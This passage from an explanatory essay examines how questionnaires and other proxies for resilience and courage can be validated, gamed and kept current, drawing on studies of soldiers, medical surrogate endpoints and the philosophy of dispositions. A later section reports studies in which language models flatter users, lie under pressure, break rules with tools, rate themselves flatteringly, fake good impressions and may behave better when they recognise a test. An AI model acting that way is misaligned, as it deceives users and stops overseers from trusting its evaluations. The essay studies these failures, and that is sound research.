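A selection test would lose much of that protection, because a candidate who refuses the agency's mask loses a place on the rescue team, whereas a soldier could turn down the Texas study without losing anything. Using the gas to track the resilience of all 10,000 residents would be worse still, since some of them will have panic disorder and would probably have a panic attack each time they inhaled it.

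Researchers can reduce the risk by stopping early. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's obedience experiment but ended each session once it was clear whether the participant would continue past 150 volts, the point at which the actor pretending to receive the shocks first demands to be let out. In one of Milgram's own versions, 79% of the people who went past that point continued to the maximum, so the choice at 150 volts was a good guide to what they would do later. Burger found that 70% of his participants were willing to go on, without putting them through the long and distressing remainder of the original procedure.

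Burger knew where to stop only because Milgram had already run the full experiment. He also screened out people who seemed likely to find the session too upsetting. Such screening is responsible, but it makes resilience harder to measure because it removes the people who might cope worst.

### Following soldiers to war

Researchers who follow people into hardship that would have happened anyway can study stressors far more severe than a shock to the fingers. But they cannot control how much hardship each person faces, which makes resilience hard to separate from luck. US soldiers in combat jobs, such as infantry, have more PTSD than those in support jobs, but they are less likely to develop it after the same kind of exposure. A model trained to predict PTSD might therefore label infantrymen fragile because they see more fighting.

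Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues (2024), in *A prediction model for differential resilience to the effects of combat-related stressors*, tried to separate soldiers' resilience from their exposure to combat. They used the survey of soldiers bound for Afghanistan that researchers had also used to test the Army's five-question scale. An earlier model built on this survey predicted PTSD fairly well. The third of soldiers it rated at highest risk accounted for 62% of later cases. But Kessler and colleagues could not tell whether the model had identified soldiers who would react badly to combat or soldiers who would see a lot of it.

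The researchers narrowed the sample to 2,542 enlisted men in combat jobs and used 410 pieces of information collected before departure. After returning, the men reported how often they had met ten kinds of stressor, such as close calls and the deaths of comrades, and 41% counted as highly exposed. The outcome was PTSD present both two to three months and eight to nine months after return, and 132 men (5.4%) had it.

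Kessler and colleagues define resilience here as how little high exposure adds to a man's risk of PTSD. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2025) explains why nobody can observe this directly. Each soldier has one possible outcome if he meets heavy combat and another if he does not, but he lives through only one of them. Researchers can instead estimate the average difference between the two outcomes among similar soldiers.

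Kessler used a *causal forest*, a method for finding groups in which that difference is large or small. The software first adjusts for differences in how likely soldiers were to see heavy combat. It then repeatedly divides the soldiers, for example into those above and below age 25, choosing each division so that the effect of combat differs as much as possible between the two sides. It repeats this process many times and combines the results. The researchers built the model on 60% of the soldiers and tested it on the other 40%, which guards against mistaking chance patterns for real ones.

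| Soldiers, by the model's prediction | Percentage points that high combat stress added to the risk of lasting PTSD |
|---|---|
| Most resilient fifth | 1.1 |
| Second fifth | 5.1 |
| Third fifth | 3.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 5.7 |
| Least resilient fifth | 17.1 |

High stress raised the rate of lasting PTSD by 17.1 percentage points in the least resilient fifth and by 3.8 points in the other four fifths as a group. The least resilient fifth therefore accounted for about half of the lasting PTSD that high stress caused. The 17.1 estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 28, but the difference is large enough to help an army decide whom to support.

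The model would be less useful for choosing 200 rescuers, because it picked out a vulnerable minority but did not reliably rank everyone else. The third fifth did better than the second, which the model had rated more resilient. Even among the men it rated least resilient, high stress added only about one case of lasting PTSD for every six men. Almost half of the variation in its predictions came from how distressed a man had been in the month before he left, so the model, like the Army's yearly questionnaire, works largely by finding people who are already struggling.

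The results also depend on the assumption that the study measured everything that affects both exposure and illness, which Sverdrup and colleagues call fundamentally untestable. If reckless men sought out danger and were also prone to PTSD for some unmeasured reason, the model would overestimate the danger's effect on PTSD. The men also reported their combat experiences after coming home, and those already in distress may have remembered more of these experiences.

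Kessler and colleagues suggest that lasting PTSD might fall by half if training could make the least resilient fifth as resilient as the rest. The model can only identify whom to train, so a trial is needed to find out whether any training achieves this.

### Why many predictors still predict individuals poorly

Bonanno and colleagues describe a "resilience paradox" in which researchers can predict quite well how many people will stay healthy after a potentially traumatic event, but not which ones, even with 410 predictors available. Across 63 analyses, an average of 66% of people stayed healthy throughout. In one study of soldiers with substantial combat exposure, the figure was 81%, so predicting that every soldier would stay healthy would have been right about four times out of five. Yet the correlations between individual traits and staying healthy are typically below 0.30. Analyses that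 consider several predictors explain 1% to 6% of the variance, equivalent to correlations of 0.10 to 0.24.

Bonanno's explanation is that situations vary and every trait or habit has drawbacks as well as benefits. Bonanno and colleagues compare people to gazelles that sometimes walk towards a cheetah instead of fleeing. This warns the herd and shows the cheetah that it has been seen, but the cheetah sometimes catches them. Approaching would seem to make little difference when averaged over many encounters, even though it may save or kill a gazelle on a particular day. In people, distraction and hiding one's feelings can help in some situations, and seeking support can backfire in others.

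If a habit correlates 0.4 with coping in six out of ten situations and −0.3 in the other four, its average correlation is only about 0.12. Adding more habits of this kind helps less than one might expect, because each contributes only its small average effect. Machine learning can look for combinations of traits and has improved predictions, but Bonanno and colleagues think it has not yet explained how resilient people adapt.

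They propose that what matters is flexibility, by which they mean working out what a situation demands, choosing a suitable response and changing course if it fails. In a study of people who had been through trauma, those who were better at carrying out these steps in sequence had fewer symptoms. But the evidence is still limited, and no study has shown that training can improve flexibility as a whole.

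Luck may also explain the weak predictions. Two equally steady residents may fare differently after a flood because one has a prompt insurer and the other loses her job. If such luck dominates, no measurement of the person will predict much. The agency could get some evidence about which explanation is right by testing residents on the specific demands of floods. Bonanno's account implies that this test should predict better than a general one, because it removes much of the variation between situations. If luck is the main cause, the test should do little better.

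### How many people a check needs

Any check against real hardship needs enough people to meet that hardship. For example, the agency might want to know whether its questionnaire has a validity of 0.30, which would be respectable, or only 0.10. To compare correlations, statisticians first convert them to a scale on which random error is about the same size whatever the value of r:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

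This gives a z of 0.310 for r = 0.30 and 0.100 for r = 0.10. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of telling the two apart is

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / (z₁ − z₂))²

which comes to about 180. All of them must have been through the hardship, since a resident who stayed dry says nothing about how well the questionnaire predicts coping with floods.

The formula assumes a criterion that varies by degrees, such as a symptom score. If the criterion is a diagnosis, the number of people who fall ill matters much more than the total. About 4% of the Marines in the heart rate study developed PTSD, and at that rate a study of 180 people would have about seven cases. People who fall ill should have scored about 0.67 standard deviations worse beforehand than those who stay well if r is 0.30, and about 0.22 worse if r is 0.10. But with seven cases, the measured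 gap has a standard error of about 0.38, so the study would tell the two validities apart only about one time in five.

| Criterion | People who must go through the hardship | Cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom score | 180 | Not applicable |
| Failing to stay well, if a third of people do | 330 | 110 |
| A diagnosis, if 4% of people get one | 1,000 | 40 |

(The last two rows assume that proneness to illness follows a bell curve and that r describes how well the questionnaire predicts it.)

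The study must also begin with many more people than it needs at the end. In the Afghanistan survey, about 71% of the soldiers who deployed completed both later follow-ups, and about 41% of Kessler's sample experienced high stress. At those rates, the agency would have to enrol about 3,400 people to finish with 1,000 who had experienced high stress. In the earlier example, the river floods the homes of about 300 residents in an ordinary year, so reaching 1,000 flooded residents would take more than three years, longer than the government has allowed.

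The agency could run the study with agencies on other rivers, or it could use a symptom score instead of a diagnosis, as Orr's team did when none of its trainees fell ill. A symptom score makes the study feasible, but most of the differences it records are between people who are well. A questionnaire might predict who sleeps badly for a week after a flood but not who is ill a year later.

### What medicine requires of a stand-in

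Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. It can take years for enough heart attacks to occur in a trial, so they often measure something that changes sooner, such as the thickness of an artery wall. They call this a *surrogate endpoint*, and they have worked out in more detail than psychologists when one measurement can replace another in judging a treatment.

This approach starts with a 1989 paper by the statistician Ross Prentice. According to *Informed decision-making*, Prentice wanted a surrogate that could safely be used to draw conclusions about the true outcome, so that a trial finding no effect on the surrogate should also be valid evidence of no effect on the outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions for such a surrogate. In the valley, the treatment is a course, the surrogate is the questionnaire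 score and the outcome is whether a resident stays well after a flood.

1. The course changes how many residents stay well.
2. The course changes scores.
3. Residents' scores are related to whether they stay well.
4. Among residents with the same score, those who took the course fare no differently from those who did not.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because the score must capture the whole effect of the course. A hypothetical example shows how this condition exposes gaming. Without a course, 40 of every 100 flooded residents have high scores, and 10% of the high scorers fall ill, compared with 20% of the low scorers. A course turns 30 of the low scorers into high scorers, either by teaching them the right answers or by making them as resilient as the original high scorers.

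| Per 100 flooded residents | No course | Course changes only answers | Course changes resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Illness among high scorers | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| Illness among low scorers | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Total who fall ill | 16 | 16 | 13 |

Scores rise equally in both courses, but a high score means something different after each. If the course changed only people's answers, high scorers who took it fall ill more often than high scorers who did not, so the fourth condition fails. The first condition also fails, because the total number of people who fall ill has not changed.

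Few real measures are likely to meet Prentice's requirement. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, because a treatment nearly always has some effect that the surrogate misses. The 2024 reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

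Passing would not be conclusive either. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that a surrogate can meet the criteria without any causal link between a treatment's effect on it and the effect on the outcome. One reason is that the surrogate and the outcome may share causes, as a resting heart marker and PTSD might. In that case, comparing people who happen to have the same score may not show what would happen if an experiment set their scores.

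Sometimes a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though the two usually improve together. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the best-known example of this *surrogate paradox*. Patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die of heart disease, so researchers used these irregularities as a surrogate for cardiac deaths. Regulators approved a drug that reduced them, but later trials found that it significantly increased deaths.

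The agency could make the same mistake with a course that teaches residents to regard distress as weakness. Residents might then rate themselves as tougher but be less willing to see a doctor if they became depressed after a flood. More of them would end up ill, even if tougher residents had always done better in the past.

A later approach in medicine is to check whether the treatment changes the outcome only in people whose surrogate it has also changed. Another is to compare many trials to see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. The agency could try this second approach with courses in different valleys, but each course would add only one data point, and only after a flood. The two trials of breathing training for soldiers are far too few for such a comparison.

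All of these methods require data on the true outcome at some stage. Medicine saves effort only afterwards, when it uses an established surrogate to judge the next treatment. Even then, according to the artery study, a marker may meet the criteria for one intervention and fail them for another. A questionnaire that correctly reflected the benefit of counselling could therefore be misleading about the benefit of a course in positive thinking.

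### Signs that a proxy needs rechecking

A questionnaire that was valid when the agency adopted it can track resilience less closely as instructors learn what raises the score. The most direct sign is that people with a given score fare worse than people with the same score did before. In the table above, illness among high scorers rose from 10% to 14% when a course taught only the answers. An agency would need about 900 flooded high scorers from before the course and another 900 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. By then it could have spent years paying for a useless course.

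The agency should therefore watch between floods for warning signs that are easier to check, such as a gap between the score it rewards and measures that nobody is trying to raise. If residents' self-ratings climb for two years while their neighbours' ratings of them stay flat, the agency has reason to doubt the self-ratings, although the neighbours may be slow to notice a change. It could also replace some of the questions with new ones that have the same meaning. Residents who have become better at handling setbacks should do well on both the old and new questions, whereas those who have learned the answers will do better on the old ones.

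A jump in scores in the month when instructors' bonuses begin is more likely to come from gaming than a slow rise over several years. So is a rise that disappears when residents fill in the form anonymously. A growing share of residents who give the top answer to everything is also a warning sign.

Drift can also happen without gaming. Newcomers may understand the questions differently, and a questionnaire that the agency checked against slow winter floods may not predict how people cope when a dam bursts at night. A new course is a reason to recheck the questionnaire even if there are no warning signs, because the old evidence came from a different course.

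The agency can prepare for a recheck before it knows when the next flood will come. If it introduces a new course village by village in random order, and a flood comes before the last village has joined, it can fairly compare residents who have taken the course with residents who have not. It would then learn whether the course had helped people as well as raised their scores.

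## The same proxies applied to language models

The river agency has to wait for a flood to check people's questionnaire answers against their behavior. If it hands its work to an AI system, it will also want to know how that system behaves under pressure, such as whether it would report honestly in a year of bad figures. This check is much quicker with a *language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots, because the model can fill in a questionnaire and be put in the situation it describes on the same day.

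Researchers give models human questionnaires mainly because they are quick and easy to run. A model can rate a few dozen statements in seconds. Tests of conduct, in which a model works through a task of many steps with an incentive to cheat, take a lot of work to build and are hard to score. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that these tests also cover only a small fraction of the situations a model may meet in use.

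### Broad traits and specific intentions

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on self-control and the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and neuroticism. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that some carried penalties. To measure flattery, the researchers had each model answer a moral dilemma, showed it a user's opposite opinion and counted how often its answer changed.

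The models' questionnaire answers looked like those of someone with a personality. They were steadier in models trained to follow instructions than in the same models before that training, and the traits correlated with each other much as they do in people. But only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Since chance alone would make about 5% of links significant, the answers probably had some connection with behavior, but its direction couldn't be predicted from human psychology.

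Broad traits predict single actions poorly in people too, so the questionnaire might have been at fault. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 models and four tasks. Besides the Big Five, its questions covered specific intentions, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game used as one of the tasks. It ran each model 54 times per task with varied settings. In half the runs, the questions covered one way of behaving, such as judging independently, and in the other half an opposing one, such as deferring when uncertain. The correlations show whether a model's conduct varied with its answers from run to run, not whether the questionnaire can pick the better of two models.

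| Behaviour | Link with answers, same conversation | Link with answers, separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour between the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving way to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average for specific intentions over the first three behaviours was 0.40, close to the figure for such questions in people. For the Big Five, the figure was no higher than 0.07 on any of the three. Including stereotypes lowers the average for specific intentions to 0.25, because models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias made *more* stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected something like this, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes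 show it more. A tester could reverse the score, but would first have to measure the behaviour to know that it needed reversing.

They describe two ways a model's questionnaire answers can come to match its conduct. Training can shape both, or the questionnaire can prime the conduct. A language model generates each reply from everything earlier in the conversation, so a questionnaire about judging independently, if it is still in the conversation with the model's answers, works as a mild instruction to judge independently.

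Starting the task in a fresh conversation removes the priming. The link for honesty mostly remained, which suggests a common cause, though the researchers call that conclusion provisional. The link for flattery disappeared because behavior changed much more than answers did. Models gave fairly similar answers about flattery in both set-ups, but several that almost never gave way to the user straight after the questionnaire did so 75% to 100% of the time in a fresh conversation. A safety check that ran the questionnaire and the task in one conversation would have passed these models. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall.

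The Army's five-question scale also did better when recruits reported everything in one survey. That shared setting could distort only what recruits reported, whereas earlier text can change how a model behaves.

### Whose behaviour the answers describe

Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model's account of itself describes that particular model. They used nine tests of behaviours such as flattery, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using software tools. For each of 12 model set-ups, they measured how often each behaviour occurred in different situations, then compared those rates with several kinds of forecast.

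| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, with only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
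| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking about a model by name did not help, as it should have if the model had special knowledge of its own tendencies. Larger and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no detectable advantage in self-knowledge. The answers seem to reflect a general picture of how AI assistants behave, perhaps learned from text about them.

As a counterpart to peer ratings, the researchers in the same experiment gave a separate model a record of how the tested model had behaved in other situations. The separate model's forecasts correlated at 0.28 with the tested model's behaviour, compared with 0.19 for the tested model's own forecasts from the same record. Observers' ratings also predict people's job performance better than self-reports do, so the agency would be wise to judge its AI system by the system's record rather than by an interview.

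### Answers that make a good impression

The only reliable effect of naming the model was to make the forecasts more flattering. Models' forecasts for harmful behaviours were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how much models can change their answers to make a good impression when told to. They had nine models play 50 invented characters, each with a known Big Five profile, and told the models either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. The models rated 60 statements one at a time and also compared them in 30 pairs. The researchers matched the statements in each pair for desirability to within 0.18 points on a nine-point scale.

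When models rated statements one at a time, every model told to impress shifted towards the socially approved end of all five traits, about as much as people do when told to fake. Pairing the statements made these shifts considerably smaller, often close to zero, although some models still shifted noticeably. Paired answers also recovered the characters' true profiles less well, though correlations mostly stayed above 0.50. This may be partly because pairing gave 30 answers instead of 60.

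This is a good result for forced choice, which seems to have reduced inflation less in people, though the human studies measured it on a different scale. But the researchers had assigned the "true profile" to the model. Recovering it shows that a model can play a character consistently through a questionnaire, but doesn't show how the model will act.

### Stated values, choices and work

Written dilemmas are a step closer to conduct than questionnaires. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard questionnaire on values with their choices in 3,000 situations drawn from Reddit. The models' answers and choices correlated at 0.32 on average, only slightly below the 0.41 among 47 people who did a shorter version. The larger difference was that people's choices varied widely, while every pair of models made nearly identical choices, with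 correlations of 0.99 or 1.00, so the test could not help anyone choose between models.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements about traits such as impulsiveness and emotion regulation into requests for advice. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive course more than half the time. In one scenario, a manager who is as afraid of layoffs as the team asks whether to admit that fear. Nine in ten human raters advised hiding it, while Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it. Reasoning explicitly before responding may not make models behave as they describe themselves. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) found that dialogue written by models departed from their stated values even when they reasoned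 this way first.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) went beyond what models say in advice and dialogue and tested whether their preferences affect their effort. Seven models chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and the researchers used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings were coherent enough to predict about 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who did not know the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

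The judges could detect differences in effort. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, they preferred that version 77% of the time. Work done for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached. The models' output therefore responded to what the prize would fund, but their own rankings had no detectable influence on that output.

Other results give more support to stated preferences as a predictor of conduct. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' advice about donations and which requests they refused, though the effects on performance were mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earned a donation, models' persistence depended on who would receive it. In strategic games, however, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026)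 found that models gave less weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than their answers on preference tests had implied. Preferences seem to affect only some kinds of conduct, and nobody can yet predict which.

### Readings from inside the model

A model's closest equivalent to a heartbeat is its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can, for example, compare the activations behind happy and sad replies to find a direction that separates them. A *probe* measures how far the current activations lie in that direction. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

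Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, prompt a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and locate its neutral behaviour between those extremes. Their scores varied much less than questionnaire scores when the wording changed. This makes the scores more reliable, but they may still not predict how the model behaves.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared probes of model activations with self-ratings in eight fairly small models. After each turn of a conversation, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, from 0 to 9. Where ratings and probes were positively linked, the probe reading from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the reading taken just after it explained 13.6%. Asking the question shifted the reading by about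 three standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. Researchers who want to know a model's state during a task should therefore read the activations without asking.

Researchers can also change a probe's reading directly, which heart markers do not allow. Martorell and Bianchi added the probe's direction to the model's activations. An independent model then compared pairs of replies and correctly identified the one that better expressed the intended state in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model tested and the state. The direction therefore affects the tone of a reply. Researchers would need a separate test to determine whether it also affects conduct under pressure.

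### Rerunning and retraining

Unlike a soldier, a model can face the same task both with and without pressure. The agency could have its AI system write the annual report 400 times with good figures, and 400 times with bad figures and a manager demanding success. The difference between the two sets in the percentage of reports containing a false statement would give the effect of pressure to within about 7 percentage points.

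It does take many runs. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that two models' answers on a subjective task changed between identical queries, though their answers in mathematics were consistent. The test situations must also resemble the ones that matter. Blandfort and Pawar found that behaviour in newly invented scenarios of the same general kind correlated at only 0.14 with behaviour in the original tests. They add that a model might recognise a test and behave better in it, much as participants in the mouse experiment could suspect that no shock was coming.

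Running each model more times does not increase the number of models being compared, which is what matters when testing whether a questionnaire can identify the most honest one. With 11 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences between models' answers correlate with differences in their behaviour, and think questionnaires could help people choose a model. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested 25 models and found that self-ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked. Their study is the better guide because its sample is larger, although it measured the models' advice rather than their actions.

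Language models also differ greatly from people in how easily someone can change their answers. An instructor has to coach residents one class at a time, whereas a developer can train a model on the questionnaire itself, and every copy will then give the approved answers. Even a short instruction can change a model's answers. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models' self-ratings clearly predicted whether they had received the instruction, with coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4 depending on its wording. The coefficients for flattery, which agreeableness predicts in people, were between −0.05 and 0.32. Kocielnik and colleagues tried longer character descriptions, which made self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but did not restore their link to behaviour in any model. Rewarding such answers during training would mean optimising a correlated proxy, as the simulated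 cars did when they blocked the on-ramps.

Training a model to describe itself accurately can also change how it behaves. Blandfort and Pawar found this when they trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models' forecasts of their behaviour could improve, but the forecasts partly described the models as they had been before the training.

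## Whether a proxy good enough to optimise must bring hardship back

A record of how a language model behaved before training stops describing the model once training has changed it. The river agency's flood data go out of date in the same way. If the last flood showed that residents with high scores coped well, it showed this about residents whom nobody had yet coached. Once the agency starts raising scores it needs newer evidence, and that evidence has to come from people in trouble. There is therefore an argument that nobody can keep optimising a measure of resilience or courage without hardship:

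1. Resilience and courage are dispositions that people show only under hardship.
2. Researchers can validate a proxy only against occasions when people showed the trait.
3. Optimising the proxy changes its link with the trait.
4. The agency must therefore repeat the validation for as long as it optimises.

If all of this is right, an agency that keeps raising the score needs a continuing supply of people in hardship, even though the questionnaire itself doesn't expose anyone to hardship.

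### Reading fragility from the glass

We can know that a glass is fragile without breaking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions, philosophers widely agree that at least some dispositions have a *causal basis*, such as the microscopic structure that would make a glass shatter when struck. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that every disposition must have one. If the laws of nature and the state of a glass determine in advance that a knock will break it, then something about the glass must be enough, together with the knock, to cause the breaking, and that is the causal basis.

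Other philosophers reply that an electron's charge is a disposition with no underlying basis, because electrons seem to have no parts. This matters little to the agency, because people do have parts, and courage presumably has some basis in the brain. Anyone who could read that basis would recognise a brave woman who had never been in danger.

People learned which structures make glass fragile by breaking glass. That knowledge applies to an unbroken pane because panes of the same composition are alike in the ways that affect fragility. Similarly, examining the basis of a resident's resilience can spare them a flood, but only if other people with the same basis have already been through one.

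People also differ from one another much more than panes of glass do, and two brave people may have different bases for their courage. In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) consider genetic markers, brain measurements and physiological measures for detecting a person's moral "essence". They conclude that all existing ones are too indirect or too noisy to reveal much about an individual's general morality, and will remain so for the foreseeable future.

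Even a perfect reading would sometimes differ from what the person went on to do. On the simplest account of dispositions, a thing is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it. Philosophers have found several kinds of counterexample to this account, and most have a counterpart in the valley.

A *mask* blocks the behaviour a disposition would normally produce but leaves the disposition in place. A glass in thick packing material is still fragile, though it would survive a knock. A resident may be fragile in the same sense and still come through a flood well because her neighbours look after her.

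A *fink* changes a disposition at the moment of the test. The standard example is a dead electrical wire connected to a device that makes it live whenever something is about to touch it. Some people may be like this wire, becoming steady only when a flood comes and they have to be. Others may be calm on any ordinary day but unable to stay calm after two nights without sleep. A measurement taken in spring would describe both kinds of people accurately at the time, but it would be wrong about how steady they are during the flood.

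A *mimicker* produces the behaviour without the disposition. A man looks brave when he wades into a river, even if he does it only because he fears his team leader more than the water, so conduct can also mislead.

Some philosophers deny that the packed glass is a counterexample. They say it is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. The agency could draw a similar distinction and decide whether it wants residents who cope as they now live, neighbours included, or residents who would cope alone. Both aims are sensible, but they need different criteria.

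Another proposal, by the philosophers Manley and Wasserman, is that one thing is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger share of the possible cases in which something strikes it. Nobody has a good way of counting these cases, but the idea fits resilience well. A resilient person would cope with most possible floods, and an actual flood shows how they cope with only one of them.

So not every person must meet hardship before their character can be known, but some people must have. Unlike with glass, nobody yet knows which internal features to look for in people.

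### Whether there is a broad trait to read

A more radical doubt is that courage, in the agency's sense, may hardly exist. *Situationism* is the view that people's circumstances explain differences in their behaviour better than their character does. If Jim is courageous, we expect him to do his duty on a sinking ship even if nobody has seen him on one. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, argues that such predictions are often unreliable and that, to put it crudely, "people typically lack character". The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further, writing that there may be no such thing as character, though he later qualified this.

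One of Doris's main examples is a 1972 experiment in which the psychologists Isen and Levin left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers and nothing for others. As each caller left, a woman working with them dropped a folder of papers. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes that this study has had replication problems, but describes others that make a similar point. In one, people heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room, and 70% of those who were alone helped, versus 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

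Doris accepts *local* traits, which are stable but tied to narrow circumstances, so he does not think that behaviour is random. *Virtue, character and situation*, a reply to the situationists, gives "sailing-in-rough-weather-with-friends-courage" as an example of the traits they have in mind.

Situationism increases the agency's need for hardship, even though it removes the need to validate broad traits by denying that they exist. The agency could still try to measure a local trait, such as steadiness in river floods, but evidence from combat or bereavement would then be of little use. It would need evidence from floods, and perhaps only from floods of a similar kind.

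The evidence for broad traits is better than Doris allowed. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter, reviews a study that followed college students for nine days. Their reports of how honest, compassionate or fair they were being at one moment correlated between 0.35 and 0.74 with their reports later the same day. Averages over one half of the study correlated between 0.66 and 0.97 with averages over the other half. Students who like to think of themselves as honest could report being honest each time, however they behaved, but a study in which coders judged recorded snippets of speech also found correlations above 0.47. Neither study put anyone in danger, so they are better evidence of stable character in everyday life than of courage in a crisis.

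A broad tendency towards honesty can be real and measurable even when honesty in one situation only weakly predicts honesty in another. Hartshorne and May found in 1928 that children's honesty correlated only about 0.20 between situations, which is the figure sceptics cite most often. But the formula for averaging several raters also works for averaging several situations. If every pair of situations correlates at 0.20, a child's average over ten situations correlates 0.71 with the average over ten others.

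Even a good proxy for the general trait would still be a poor guide to any single occasion. On the same assumption, a complete record of a child's honesty would correlate only about 0.45 (√0.20) with what the child did next. If courage is similar, no proxy for the general trait could predict conduct in one flood any better than that, though a proxy for the local trait might.

Other replies question the experiments. *Errors about errors* (2002) argues that their situations are inadequate tests of a character trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on character cites one of the few studies of bystanders outside the laboratory, which examined 219 security-camera recordings of aggression in public places in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of cases. This doesn't show that most people are brave, because the average incident had about 16 bystanders, of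 whom fewer than 4 stepped in.

Psychologists have also proposed an inner basis for character. In the *cognitive-affective personality system*, or CAPS, a person has a fairly stable network of beliefs, desires, goals and feelings, and different situations activate different parts of it. A child at a summer camp may react one way to teasing and another way to an adult's warning, and a second child may react differently to both, but each child's pattern of reactions stays the same. On this model, an apparently inconsistent person can have a consistent character. But CAPS doesn't give the agency anything new to measure. Researchers still learn about these beliefs, desires, goals and feelings by asking people or watching them, and one psychologist has complained that the model merely gives common sense new labels.

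### Hardship that nobody arranged

Even if the agency does need to see how people behave in hardship, it doesn't have to arrange any. The soldiers in the studies of Afghanistan and Iraq were going to war anyway, and the river floods some homes every year, as happens in other valleys too. The agency could also learn from private misfortunes. If one resident in a hundred dies each year, about 100 families in the valley are bereaved whatever the agency does.

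Data from a past flood can show whether a questionnaire predicted how residents coped before anyone had coached them. That is enough for choosing a rescue team under similar conditions, but it can't show whether the scores still predict coping after people take a new course. Testing that requires some people to take the course and then face hardship, so at least some of the evidence has to come after optimisation has begun.

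Bereavement is common enough to provide it, but coping with a death may draw on different strengths from coping with a ruined house. The mismatch is worse for courage. *Character and Consistency* points out that Aristotle identifies the brave person by their standing firm in the most terrifying crises, not just in any frightening situation. Sun and Schwitzgebel note that acts such as heroically saving a life may reveal a great deal about someone, but are too rare to help distinguish among the 90% or more of people who are morally typical.

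### Optimising less hard

The amount of fresh evidence the agency needs also depends on how strongly it optimises the proxy. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the different forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, with manipulation by intelligent adversaries coming last. In simulations of AI training, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that as a system optimises a proxy, the true reward commonly rises at first and later falls. One remedy is to stop early. If designers can put an upper bound on how far the proxy diverges from the goal, they can work out which goals are compatible with the proxy and use them to decide when to stop.

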